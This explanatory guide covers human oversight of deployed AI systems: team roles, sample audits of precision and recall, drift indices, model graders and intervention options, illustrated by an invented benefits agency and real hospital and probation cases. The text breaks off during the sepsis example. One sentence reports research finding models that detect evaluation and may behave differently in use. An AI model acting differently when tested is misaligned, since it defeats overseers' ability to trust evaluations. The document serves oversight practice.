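# Human oversight teams for AI systems in use: monitoring, intervention and organisation in government agencies

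## What is an oversight team, and why does an AI system need one after release?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching an AI system while people rely on it, and correcting or stopping it when it causes or threatens harm. Hospitals need it for software that reads scans, employers for software that scores job interviews, and government agencies for software that helps decide who gets a benefit or must repay one. An oversight team is the group of people an organisation formally assigns to this work. The definition includes formal assignment because oversight rarely arises on its own. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to name its overseers, train them and fit them into its structure.

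An AI system in use usually involves two organisations. The provider builds or supplies the system, and the deployer uses it in its own work, as a benefits agency does when it buys software to check claims. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, take both terms from the European Union's AI Act, but the terms are also useful outside the law. An operator is a person who works with the system's outputs day to day, such as a caseworker.

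*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines deployment as the period that begins when someone puts a system into at least partial working operation. By that definition, a trial on real claims in a single office counts as deployment.

Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any type of measurement of a system in deployment. Gaube and colleagues use a narrower meaning, in which the overseer compares what the system does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. This meaning suits an oversight team better, because the team needs a standard to judge whether a measurement calls for action. Monitoring here therefore means repeated measurement against set standards. Intervention is any action that changes an output, the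 system or its use after monitoring shows a risk. It ranges from correcting one decision to switching the system off.

### The example agency

The example agency is an invented benefits agency that handles 10,000 claims a week. It bought an AI system from a software company to check every claim. The system flags 1,000 claims a week as overpaid, of which 480 are right and 520 are wrong. It also misses 120 overpaid claims among the 9,000 it does not flag.

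| | Overpaid | Not overpaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 120 | 8,880 | 9,000 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The system finds 80% of the overpaid claims (480 of 600), but 52% of the claims it flags belong to people who owe nothing. Caseworkers open each flagged claim and decide whether the agency will ask for money back. A real agency would not know all the figures in the table. It would learn about the 120 missed claims only if someone checked the unflagged ones.

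### Why testing before release is not enough

The provider can and should test such a system before the agency uses it, for instance on old claims whose correct answers are known. Rao and colleagues call such evaluations valuable but point out that most take place in controlled settings. Their report draws on three workshops, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. It is therefore a good record of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how much harm monitoring prevents.

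Many AI systems can produce different outputs from the same input, so a passed test shows only that the system got it right on that occasion. This applies above all to generative AI, which writes text or carries out tasks and is the kind Rao and colleagues mainly have in mind. A simpler system that computes a score by a fixed formula will give the same claim the same score every time, so variation is a minor worry if the example agency uses one.

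Change over time is a worry for both kinds. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists shifts in the data and in people's behaviour in response to the system's outputs. Both could easily happen at a benefits agency. If Parliament changes an income rule, or claimants work out which entries on the form attract a flag, the provider's test results no longer reflect the claims the agency receives. This is usually called drift, which means a change in the data, the setting or the system that can make outputs less accurate.

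Some conditions existed all along, but nobody planned for them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing a highway against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal. The training data contained too few scenes like this.

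People also use systems in ways that no tester anticipated. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot of 2016, as an example of a use that emerged only after release. A manager at the example agency might start using the list of flags to decide whose payments can wait. A test of how well the system finds overpayments would not show whether that is fair.

Rao and colleagues also note that researchers have found models that can detect when they are being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that these models behave differently in use. Better tests of the ordinary kind would not remove that suspicion, but monitoring during deployment can at least show how a model behaves in use.

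Oversight does not replace testing. The EDPS warns against relying on overseers to compensate for a defective product, and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. The system's providers assumed that oncologists would catch its mistakes, but many of the doctors lacked the time and tools to do so, or did not understand the system well enough to challenge it.

Plans for monitoring AI after release seem to be rare even in medicine, which is comparatively heavily regulated. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a surveillance plan for deployment. Tools without a plan may still be monitored, and medical products differ from benefits software, but the figure is low enough to be worrying.

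### The task layer and the oversight layer

The framework of Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer includes the task itself, the AI system, any people who use the system, and the rules and procedures around them. The oversight layer has matching parts: the task of reducing risk, any tools that help with it, such as a dashboard, the overseers, and the organisation of their work. The overseers watch the whole task layer, including the software. If caseworkers lack time to read files, that is a fault in the task layer even when the software runs perfectly.

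Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer into at least three:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs and tries to correct or stop a bad one before it does harm.
- Systemic oversight looks at many outputs together, over days or weeks, and changes the system or the way people use it so that the same harm does not recur.
- Compliance oversight checks the system and its use against laws, regulations and contracts, and can enforce them.

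At every layer, the overseers repeat the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding, and intervening. The intervention changes the task layer, which gives them something new to monitor.

Gaube and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a hospital AI tool that checks CT scans of the head for bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. Suppose it marks a calcification, a harmless deposit that can mislead such tools, as a bleed. The radiologist monitors the tool by reading the scan alongside its output, and notices that they do not match. She assesses the risk that the patient may get unnecessary treatment if the report is left unchanged. She decides to override the output, replacing it with her own finding, and intervenes by changing the report.

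She cannot tell from one scan whether the tool is getting worse. At the systemic layer, a clinical safety officer reviews summaries of false alarms and missed bleeds, perhaps weekly or monthly, to judge whether a cluster of errors is chance or a pattern. If it is a pattern, a governance committee can decide to limit the tool to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead carries out that decision by suspending the tool for the affected conditions and reporting the problem to the vendor. At the compliance layer, compliance officers and regulators compare the same evidence with the tool's approved uses, and can demand retraining or withdraw the approval.

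The paper applies its template to four fields (hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and radiology), which shows that the categories fit quite different kinds of work. In the hiring exercise, the template also revealed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Because these exercises were done only on paper, they support using the framework to find gaps in a plan but do not show whether an organisation that adopts it will do less harm.

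### Approving each output and supervising a running system

People often call any human involvement with an AI system a "human in the loop". Baum and Laux think the phrase hides a difference in how the human affects decisions. In their terms, a human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's input, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent or change them. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

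A small change in procedure can turn a gate into a switch. Suppose the example agency sends a repayment letter only after a caseworker approves the flag. The caseworker is a gate, and in a busy week unread flags pile up. The agency then speeds up the process by sending the letter after two days unless she objects. This makes her a switch, although officially a caseworker still reviews flagged claims. Unread flags now become letters, and on average 52 in every 100 of those letters demand money from somebody who owes none.

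Even the stricter procedure requires a human decision only on the 1,000 flagged claims. The other 9,000, including the 120 missed overpayments, go through without one. Baum and Laux note that whether the label applies depends on which decision one has in mind, so the statement "our process has a human in the loop" may be true only of the flagged claims.

Supervision can also happen at different times. An overseer may watch live and step in at once, review logs every week and change how the system handles future cases, or set limits in advance on what the system may do and revise them with experience. In the first kind, unlike the second, the overseer can act before the output takes effect. A batch review on Friday therefore still belongs to the first kind if the letters it covers go out on Monday.

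Neither position guarantees oversight. Even a caseworker who approves every flag without reading it has causal control over the outcome, since no letter goes out without her approval. Baum and Laux argue that oversight also requires preparation and a real ability to intervene. Whether people in that position notice errors has to be tested in experiments. Besides letting errors through, an ineffective overseer can give people misplaced trust in the system. Johann Laux said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop.

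### Roles, and the people outside the team

The radiologist in the hospital case uses the tool to diagnose patients, which is work in the task layer, and also checks the tool, which is real-time oversight. Gaube and colleagues allow for this by treating the positions in their framework as roles, so one person may hold more than one.

Baum and Laux regard having one person both use and oversee a system as a problem that the design of the system and the work has to address, although the arrangement is convenient and probably unavoidable in a small office. A caseworker whose manager counts closed claims has a reason to accept the system's flag, but as an overseer she is supposed to doubt it. AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with software tools, make double roles more common because they ask their users to approve steps along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*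 (2026) describes how this blurs the line between user and overseer.

*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) points out that the person who operates a system may be only a user, with no oversight duty. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, gives the example of a patient who talks to a mental health chatbot. An operator joins the oversight team only when the organisation gives her the duty to monitor the system and the power to intervene.

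Developers build and repair the system, and they usually work for the provider. They may take part in systemic oversight because they can see and change things that the deployer cannot, but they see little of the office where people use the system. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) accordingly divides the monitoring of medical products between developers, who track drift and system stability, and the organisations that adopt the products, which track whether clinical work stays safe.

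It is less clear whether outside auditors belong to the oversight team. They work for another organisation, often examine a system after the event, and normally cannot override a decision while it is being made. NIST (2026) lists the relation between monitoring and auditing as an open question. Gaube and colleagues include regulators and accreditation bodies in the compliance layer of their radiology case, but only compliance officers in that layer of their hiring case. The hiring version is more practical for an agency, because the agency can assign duties to its own compliance officer but not to a regulator.

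### Who does what at the example agency

The hiring case also offers the closest model for the example agency, with a manager who judges individual applicants, a technician who follows the system as a whole and compliance officers who look into questions of fairness. Translated to benefits, the division looks like this:

| Layer | Who | What they monitor | How they can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
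| Real-time | Caseworkers, who are also the operators, and a senior caseworker | Each flagged claim, against the claimant's file | Caseworkers override wrong flags; the senior caseworker can hold back letters |
| Systemic | A data analyst at the agency, with the provider's engineers | Weekly error patterns, differences between groups of claimants, and a sample of unflagged claims | The analyst warns the other layers and can stop the flagging; the engineers adjust or retrain the system |
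| Compliance | A compliance officer | Complaints and reports from the other two layers, against the agency's legal duties | The officer can require a correction or stop the flagging |

If the caseworkers judged every flag correctly, they would override 520 a week. Suppose that 60 of those concern people with the same employer, which reports wages in an unusual format. The caseworkers can correct all 60 but will face a similar number the following week, because correcting individual claims doesn't change how the system reads the wage data. They have to tell the analyst, who can report the fault to the provider. Caseworkers never see the 120 missed overpayments, so the analyst has to find those by sampling.

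## How does the team find out that a system is getting worse?

An AI system can stay online and return answers in the right format while its accuracy or fairness declines, as Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues point out in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources. If the example agency's system began to flag the wrong people, the caseworkers would still receive a list of about 1,000 claims every week, and it would look much like the previous week's. The analyst therefore needs measurements that would change if the flags became less accurate.

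### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories in NIST report AI 800-4, published in March 2026. The right-hand column below adds one measure that the example agency could take in each.

| Category | Question | A measure for the example agency |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of flags that prove right when someone investigates a random sample |
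| Operational | Is the service reliable? | Claims that went unchecked because the system was down |
| Human factors | How do people and the system work together? | Share of flags that caseworkers override, and the time they spend on each |
| Security | Is the system open to attack or misuse? | Claims with entries just below the values that attract a flag |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the rules that apply to it? | Repayment letters without a recorded human decision, if the agency's rules require one |
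| Large-scale impacts | What are the wider effects on people? | Claimants who needed emergency help after a wrong demand for repayment |

The categories overlap, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. A sudden rise in overrides, for example, could mean that the flags have got worse or that a new manager has told caseworkers to be more careful.

Rao and colleagues drafted the categories from the first 23 of their 87 papers, partly by having three language models classify the abstracts. They then tested and revised the categories in the three workshops, held online in April and May 2025. One workshop was for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. (These figures add up to 216, although the report elsewhere gives a total of more than 250.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' comments by theme. The quotations come from notes because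 nobody recorded the sessions. The number of comments on a problem is a poor measure of how often it occurs or how much damage it does.

Several of the problems would affect the example agency. Participants knew of no accepted standard for what to measure or how. They often lacked good ground truth, meaning the correct answer for a case, established independently of the AI system. They had trouble hiring or training people to run the monitoring. One participant was unsure what the plan was for handling anomalies, which is a matter for the team's rules on intervention.

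They also struggled to combine logs from different computer systems, a problem that can stop the work altogether. At the example agency, the record of the flag might be with the software company, the caseworker's decision in the casework system, and the result of the appeal with a tribunal. Unless all three records carry the same claim number, the analyst cannot find out how many of the flags that caseworkers accepted later failed on appeal.

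Naveed and colleagues provide separate evidence that accepted methods are scarce. Of the 78 sources in their review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation of it, and only nine evaluate it in a live system. Most of the 45 are websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. Thirty sources mention unclear responsibilities and missing skills as a difficulty, and 31 mention the difficulty of tracing a fault to its cause.

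*Monitor*, part of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, lists continuous performance evaluation and anomaly detection among the elements of effective monitoring. An agency still has to decide which figures to evaluate and how large a change counts as an anomaly. The basic measures for a system that sorts claims into two groups are old and well understood.

### Precision and recall

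Precision is the share of flags that are correct. At the example agency it is 480 out of 1,000, or 48%. If it falls, more people who owe nothing come under suspicion. Recall is the share of overpaid claims that the system finds, which is 480 out of 600, or 80%. More overpayments go unnoticed when recall falls.

The team needs both precision and recall because it is easy to improve one by making the other worse. A system that flagged all 10,000 claims would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 6%. If it correctly flagged only one claim, its precision would be 100%, but it would miss the other 599 overpayments.

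Overall accuracy, the share of all claims that the system sorts correctly, is a poor measure when the problem is rare. The agency's system sorts 9,360 of 10,000 claims correctly (480 correct flags and 8,880 correct non-flags), which is 93.6%. A system that never flagged anything would score 94%, because only 600 of the claims are overpaid. The agency therefore learns very little from a vendor's high accuracy figure for such a problem.

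### Auditing a sample of flags

To measure precision, the team has to know which flags are right. Caseworkers already judge this for every flagged claim, but they can see the flag when they do. If they got into the habit of agreeing with it, the share of accepted flags would rise and the system would appear to improve. An internal audit is safer. An experienced caseworker investigates a random sample of claims from scratch and records the correct answer for each. Ideally, she sees neither the flag nor her colleague's decision, and the analyst mixes flagged and unflagged claims so that she cannot guess which were flagged.

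Random samples vary by chance, so the analyst has to decide in advance which result will count as an alarm. Suppose she audits 300 flags. If precision is still 48%, she can expect 144 to be correct, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.48 × 0.52), or about 8.7. About 95% of such samples will contain between 128 and 160 correct flags, so she can treat 127 or fewer as a sign that precision has fallen. This is a test at the 5% level, so when precision hasn't changed, about one sample in twenty will still fall outside the range, half of them above it.

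Suppose precision has really dropped to 40%, so that 600 people a week are wrongly under suspicion instead of 520. The analyst can expect 120 correct flags in a sample of 300. About 81% of samples will contain 127 or fewer, so an audit of this size detects the drop roughly four times in five.

It is much worse at detecting smaller changes. A fall to 44% would trigger the alarm only about three times in ten. To detect it four times in five, the analyst would have to audit about 1,200 flags, which is more than the system produces in a week. She can collect the sample over a longer period, but then she finds out later, and the sample may mix weeks from before and after the fall.

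The calculation also assumes that the original 48% is known exactly. A real agency would have to estimate it, and if it used another sample of 300, the chance of detecting a fall to 40% would drop from four in five to about one in two. A larger audit in the first weeks of deployment is therefore worth the expense. Participants in the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. Without one, an agency cannot tell whether a precision of 40% is a deterioration or how the system has always worked.

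### Auditing the claims that nobody flagged

An audit of only flagged claims can't detect missed overpayments, so recall could fall from 80% to 50% without affecting the result. The analyst also needs a sample from the 9,000 unflagged claims.

Missed overpayments are rare in that pile (120 in 9,000, or 1.3%), so a sample of 300 will contain about four. Finding four would show that the system misses some overpayments, but the weekly total could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to about 300, which would put recall between 61% and 94%. After ten weeks of such samples, the analyst would have about 40 misses in 3,000 claims and could narrow the range for recall to roughly 75–85%.

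If the system scores each claim and flags those above a cut-off, the analyst can work faster by taking more of her sample from claims just below the cut-off, where misses are probably more common. She then weights the results so that those claims do not count for too much. She should still sample some claims from the bottom of the range, because the most worrying misses may be claims that the system scored as perfectly safe.

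### When the right answer comes late or never

Banks have faced this problem for decades with credit scores, which estimate how likely a customer is to default on a loan. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that takes on 100 customers with an average default risk of 5% over the next 12 months. If the score is accurate, about five will default, but the bank has to wait a year to count them.

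Overpayments are different because any overpayment has already happened when the system flags the claim. The agency can pay an investigator to find out that week whether the flag was correct. If it waits for appeals to save money, it finds out later.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how delayed ground truth postpones the detection of a decline. In the simulation, a classifier deteriorates in steps of about 1.7 days, and an alarm goes off once its measured precision has dropped by more than 5% from the baseline. With immediate ground truth, the alarm went off shortly after the deterioration began, and with a delay of one week it went off several steps later. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental health outcomes, it did not go off within the simulated period. The exact timing depends on how fast the simulated classifier deteriorated, but a team that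 waits for outcomes cannot detect a decline until at least the length of the delay has passed.

Sometimes the team never finds out. Naveed and colleagues note that corrective action can itself remove the evidence. If a caseworker overrides a flag, no letter goes out and the claimant has nothing to appeal, so nobody learns whether the override was right. The audit should therefore include flags that caseworkers rejected as well as those they accepted.

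### Watching for drift

Since ground truth costs money or time, many teams also look for drift in data that they already have. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring research, distinguishes three types:

- Feature drift is a change in the data that goes into the system. More of the claimants might be old, for instance.
- Prediction drift is a change in what comes out, such as a rise in the number of flags.
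- Concept drift is a change in the relation between the data and the correct answer. If Parliament lowers an income limit, a claim with the same wages as last year's may now be an overpayment.

The survey also distinguishes natural drift, which comes from changes in the world, from drift caused by faults in the data. If an employer starts to report monthly wages in a field meant for weekly ones, incomes will appear to jump in the agency's data although nobody earns more.

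Prediction drift is the easiest to monitor because the analyst only has to count flags. If nothing has changed and the claims are independent, the weekly number will be between about 940 and 1,060 in 19 weeks out of 20. A week with 1,300 flags is worth investigating, but it does not prove that the system has got worse, since there may have been more overpayments.

For feature drift, the most common measure in banking is the population stability index. The analyst divides claimants into bands and compares each band's share of claims now with its share in an earlier period, usually the one from which the developers took their data. The index is the sum over all bands of

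(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the three age bands at the example agency used to contain 50%, 30% and 20% of claimants, and now contain 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Age band | Old share | New share | New − old | ln(new / old) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
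| Oldest | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.405 | 0.041 |
| **Index** | | | | | **0.063** |

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so the products are never negative and a fall in one band cannot cancel a rise in another. Du Pisanie and colleagues report that a value below 0.1 is customarily read as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and anything higher as a substantial one. The age shift at the agency would therefore raise no alarm, even though the oldest band has grown by half.

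These cut-offs are conventions that vary between users. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, calls a shift significant above 0.2. A more serious criticism is that fixed cut-offs don't account for the number of cases. According to *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), they lead banks to rebuild their models too often when samples are small and too rarely when they are large.

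The example agency is large, with 10,000 claims a week. If the age mix stayed the same, its index would exceed about 0.0006 by chance in only one week in twenty. The actual figure of 0.063 is about a hundred times that. In a small office with 50 claims a week, the index would exceed 0.1 by chance in roughly one week in twelve. The index also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one of the two periods.

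An ordinary significance test has the opposite weakness. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a population of 100,000 in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. Their test firmly rejects the idea that nothing has changed, yet hardly any practitioner would act on such a difference. They suggest a simpler measure, the overlap between the two distributions. The analyst adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band, which gives 40% + 30% + 20% = 90% for the agency. A manager with no statistical training can understand that 10% of the distribution has moved.

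### What drift measures miss

Whichever formula the analyst chooses, she learns only that the mix of claimants has changed, not why it changed or whether the system now makes more mistakes. The shift in the table is harmless if the system is equally accurate for old and young claimants, but it could add many wrong flags if the system has trouble with pension income. Du Pisanie and colleagues also warn against looking only at the average score, because two shifts can cancel out and leave it unchanged.

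A change in the income rule would be harder to detect. The claimants would be the same age and earn the same wages as before, so the index would stay at zero, and the system would flag the same claims. But the correct answers would have changed, and no method that uses only inputs and outputs can detect that. The agency usually knows when the law changes, so the analyst should order a new audit on that date rather than wait for a signal.

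Research on other systems suggests that the problem goes beyond such special cases. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the drift monitors reliably signalled the drop. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes drift and data-integrity measures as only weakly correlated with losses of performance. A fault that wipes out a whole group of data columns may have little effect, while a short delay in updating a single column may do considerable damage. Both papers propose alternatives, which look better if the usual measures fail. But *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, also notes that a shift in the data need not affect performance.

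Even so, Naveed and colleagues found that feature drift is among the properties most often monitored in their 94 sources. Only two of the sources report monitoring concept drift. Feature drift is probably monitored more often because it can be detected from the incoming data alone.

Some researchers are trying to predict a loss of accuracy without ground truth. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents D3M, an algorithm that uses disagreement between models. Roughly, if several models fit the old data equally well but disagree on the new data, the old data are no longer a good guide. D3M is meant to ignore harmless shifts, and it worked on artificial data, real images and healthcare records. However, its detection rate varied noticeably between runs, and its guarantees hold only under certain assumptions. For an agency that can investigate claims itself,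 it makes more sense to use drift measures to decide where to audit first than to replace audits with them.

### Results by group

An average can hide a serious problem for a minority. Gaube and colleagues give the fairness of decisions between groups as an example of what overseers monitor in aggregate data rather than case by case. Naveed and colleagues found comparatively little in the sources they reviewed about fairness or about methods that look for faults in particular subgroups.

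The ordinary audit may reveal a cluster of errors with a common cause. For example, a random sample of 300 flags will include about 18 of the 60 wrong flags a week that come from one employer's unusual wage format. An analyst who sorts the wrong flags by employer will probably notice the cluster.

Smaller differences are harder to find, especially in small groups. A group that accounts for one flag in twenty will have only about 15 of the 300 audited flags, and an estimate of precision from 15 cases has a margin of error of about plus or minus 25 percentage points. If the agency has reason to worry about a group, such as people with a disability, it should audit extra claims from that group.

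The analyst should also check how often the system flags people in each group who owe nothing. For all claimants together, it flags 520 out of 9,400 such people, or 5.5%. Precision can give a different impression, because it will be lower for a group that is overpaid less often than another, even when the system flags the same share of innocent people in both groups and finds the same share of overpayments.

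The more figures the analyst compares, the more false alarms she will get. If she tests 20 groups every week at the 5% level, she can expect one alarm a week from chance alone. Naveed and colleagues list badly set thresholds as a cause of alert fatigue, in which people stop responding because most alerts reveal no real problem. A sensible compromise is to test a few groups chosen in advance and, when another group shows a surprising result, to take a new sample, in which a chance difference will usually disappear.

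### Complaints and appeals

Complaints cost the agency nothing to collect and can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. For example, a claimant who writes that the agency counted her monthly wage as a weekly one tells the analyst more about that fault than an index could.

Complaints and appeals are much less useful for measuring how often the system fails. One participant in the NIST workshops expected users either to ignore requests for feedback or to respond only when unhappy. Rao and colleagues also cite research suggesting that people who suffer harm may not report it because reporting is too much trouble or because they don't know that they can. Some benefit claimants will repay money they do not owe because the letter frightens them or because they assume the agency must be right. The number of appeals may therefore fall because the letters have become more intimidating.

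Complaints also reveal only one kind of error. People who receive a wrong demand have a reason to object, but the 120 claimants whose overpayments the system missed do not. If recall dropped sharply, complaints would not increase and might decrease, since fewer people would receive letters.

The analyst can learn more from appeals by recording why each successful one succeeded and looking for repetition. Three successful appeals about the same employer in a month are a good reason to pull that employer's other claims for review, even if the overall number of appeals is normal.

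### Systems that a vendor hosts

The example agency's vendor may well run the system on its own servers. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that they could not see what outside companies did with their data and struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. A provider may also need consent to share logs that contain personal data, a problem discussed in work that Rao and colleagues cite.

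The agency can run the audits described above without the vendor, because it has the flags and the claimants' files. But it may lack the information to explain a bad result, such as the score behind a flag or the version of the software that produced it. Its contract determines whether it can demand this information from the vendor.

The agency can get part of the explanation without the vendor's help by keeping a fixed set of old claims whose correct answers it knows and running them through the system every week. If the system scores claims by a fixed formula, any change in the results from one week to the next means that someone has changed the software or its settings. If the audit shows a fall in precision while the results on the old claims stay the same, the cause is more likely a change in the new claims, the law or the data feed. The agency should keep the correct answers to itself,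 since a vendor who had them could adjust the system to do well on just these claims.

Vendors cannot report on use that bypasses the official system. Workshop participants worried about staff who use AI services on personal accounts or devices. If a caseworker pastes a difficult claim into a public chatbot, it won't appear in the agency's logs, and the analyst is more likely to hear about it from colleagues than to see it on a dashboard.

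### Generative AI

Suppose the example agency also bought a generative system to draft its repayment letters. Precision and recall do not apply directly, because a letter can be acceptable or wrong in many different ways. A draft might state the wrong amount, invent a rule or leave out the right to appeal. Drafts can vary even for the same file, so the analyst can learn from re-running old cases only if she runs each one several times.

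The team can start by breaking "a good letter" down into questions with definite answers, such as whether the amount matches the file, whether the cited rule exists, and whether that rule applies to the claimant. If the system looks up the agency's rules before it writes, Naveed and colleagues recommend assessing the search separately from the writing. When a letter cites the wrong rule, the search may have missed the right one, or the system may have found it but did not use it, and these two faults need different fixes.

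People cannot answer such questions for every letter when there are hundreds a week, so many monitoring tools use a second language model to grade the output of the first. Naveed and colleagues count this among the most prominent ways of detecting faults, especially in generative systems, while their sources cover human ratings comparatively little. Participants at the NIST workshops asked how to combine human annotation with a model that acts as judge, and the report lists the balance between automated and human monitoring as an open question.

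The team can check the grader the same way it audits flags, because the grader is also an AI system that sorts cases into two piles. Experienced caseworkers can grade a random sample of letters without seeing the AI's grades, and the analyst can then calculate the grader's precision and recall. The sample has to include letters that the grader passed, because checking only those it marked as faulty would reveal its false alarms but none of the faults it missed. Missed faults are a particular danger if the grader and the system it grades come from the same company, since both may make the same mistakes about benefits law.

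There is little independent evidence on how well commercial graders work. Naveed and colleagues report that vendors' claims and other informal sources dominate the literature on monitoring generative AI. One company in their review, Superwise, says it has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs. This suggests that its product is popular, but doesn't show how well it catches faults. An agency can run its own trial by adding letters with known mistakes to those the grader checks and counting how many it finds.

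The grader can change as well. If its provider releases a new version, the share of faulty letters may appear to double overnight even though the letters are no worse. The analyst should keep a set of letters graded by people and test each new version on them before she relies on its results. For AI agents, grading the final text is not enough, because the harm may occur at an earlier step.

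## When should the team step in, and what can it do?

When an audit shows that precision has probably fallen, the agency has to choose a response, and switching the system off is only one option. Gaube and colleagues name two preconditions for any intervention. The overseers must be able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness and coordination with colleagues. The action must also be feasible, meaning it is available at that moment and addresses the risk with acceptable drawbacks. If only the vendor can switch off the flagging at the example agency, and the vendor's support desk closes at weekends, the analyst has the authority to stop the system on a Saturday but no way to do so.

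### Six interventions, from smallest to largest

The times in this table assume that the agency has agreed each step with its provider in advance. Without such an agreement, any step that needs the provider's engineers could take weeks.

| Intervention | Who can order it | Speed | Main cost | What remains unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override one output | The caseworker | Minutes | Time to read the file | The fault behind the output |
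| Change the threshold | A senior manager, on the analyst's advice | Days, including a test | More missed overpayments, or more wrong flags | Whatever makes the scores inaccurate |
| Bar the system from some cases | The analyst | Hours or days | Manual checks, or no checks, for those cases | Errors in all other cases |
| Return to an earlier version | The analyst, through the provider's engineers | Hours | Loss of later improvements | Faults that the old version shares |
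| Suspend the system | The analyst or the compliance officer | Minutes or hours | Extra work and fewer overpayments found | The fault, and past decisions |
| Retire the system | The head of the agency | Months | A replacement, and the end of a contract | Past decisions |

An override helps one claimant, but the senior caseworker can protect many more at once by holding back a batch of letters. This is probably the fastest step because it requires no change to the software.

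Suppose a higher threshold, or cut-off score, reduces the weekly flags from 1,000 to 700, of which 400 are right. Precision rises from 48% to 57%, and 220 fewer people are wrongly suspected each week, but the system now misses 200 overpaid claims instead of 120. A manager rather than the analyst should decide how many missed overpayments the agency should accept to spare one innocent person, because that is a policy question.

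Excluding some cases from the system works if the fault is confined to a group the analyst can identify. If the agency excludes the employer with the unusual wage format, the system raises 60 fewer wrong flags a week and its precision rises to 51% (480 of 940), assuming it found no real overpayments among that employer's staff. Caseworkers then have to check those staff by hand, because the system no longer does.

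Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the problem. The analyst can check this by running the agency's fixed set of old claims through both versions. It doesn't help if the claims or the law have changed, or if the fault has been there from the start. For example, the Dutch probation service had no sound earlier version of OxRec, an algorithm it introduced in 2018 to estimate how likely a suspect or convicted person is to reoffend. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), three software faults meant that OxRec had not made correct predictions since its introduction.

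Suspending the system stops its correct flags as well as its wrong ones. If caseworkers instead opened 1,000 claims at random every week, they would find about 60 overpayments rather than 480. The agency can find some of the missed overpayments later by checking the same claims again. Suspending a system that approves payments would be more dangerous, because claimants could be left without an income if nobody took over the work.

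Retiring a system makes sense when repairing it would cost more than it is worth, or when the agency can't find out what is wrong. The agency still needs the system's records, because people may challenge decisions years later. The vendor's contract should therefore not allow the vendor to delete those records when the contract ends.

### Fixed triggers and judgement at the time

Gaube and colleagues distinguish interventions that a policy sets in advance from those that overseers decide on at the time, using their professional expertise. The example agency already has a possible trigger for the first kind, 127 or fewer correct flags in an audit of 300.

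The main advantage of a fixed trigger is that nobody has to argue for acting on it. A manager who has promised savings from the system has an incentive to dismiss a bad audit as a fluke and wait for the next one. That is harder if the manager has already signed a rule defining a bad audit. The rule also protects the analyst, who might otherwise hesitate to stop an expensive system on her own judgement.

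Fixed triggers produce false alarms. With 13 audits a year, the example agency's trigger would go off by chance about once every three years. After a single alarm, it is therefore reasonable to hold back letters and take a second sample, but not to retire the system.

A more serious weakness is that triggers cover only problems that somebody anticipated. A trigger that responds to a fall from the baseline would never have gone off for OxRec, because the baseline would have come from the faulty software. People who work with a system may notice problems that no trigger measures.

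### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an AI alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used product of the health-records company Epic, scored patients' risk and alerted staff when the score was high. Nurses reported too many alerts. The hospital's clinical AI committee made the decision three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient.

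The committee explained that the pandemic had changed the patient population. Covid-19 also causes fever, so fever had become a less reliable sign of bacterial sepsis.

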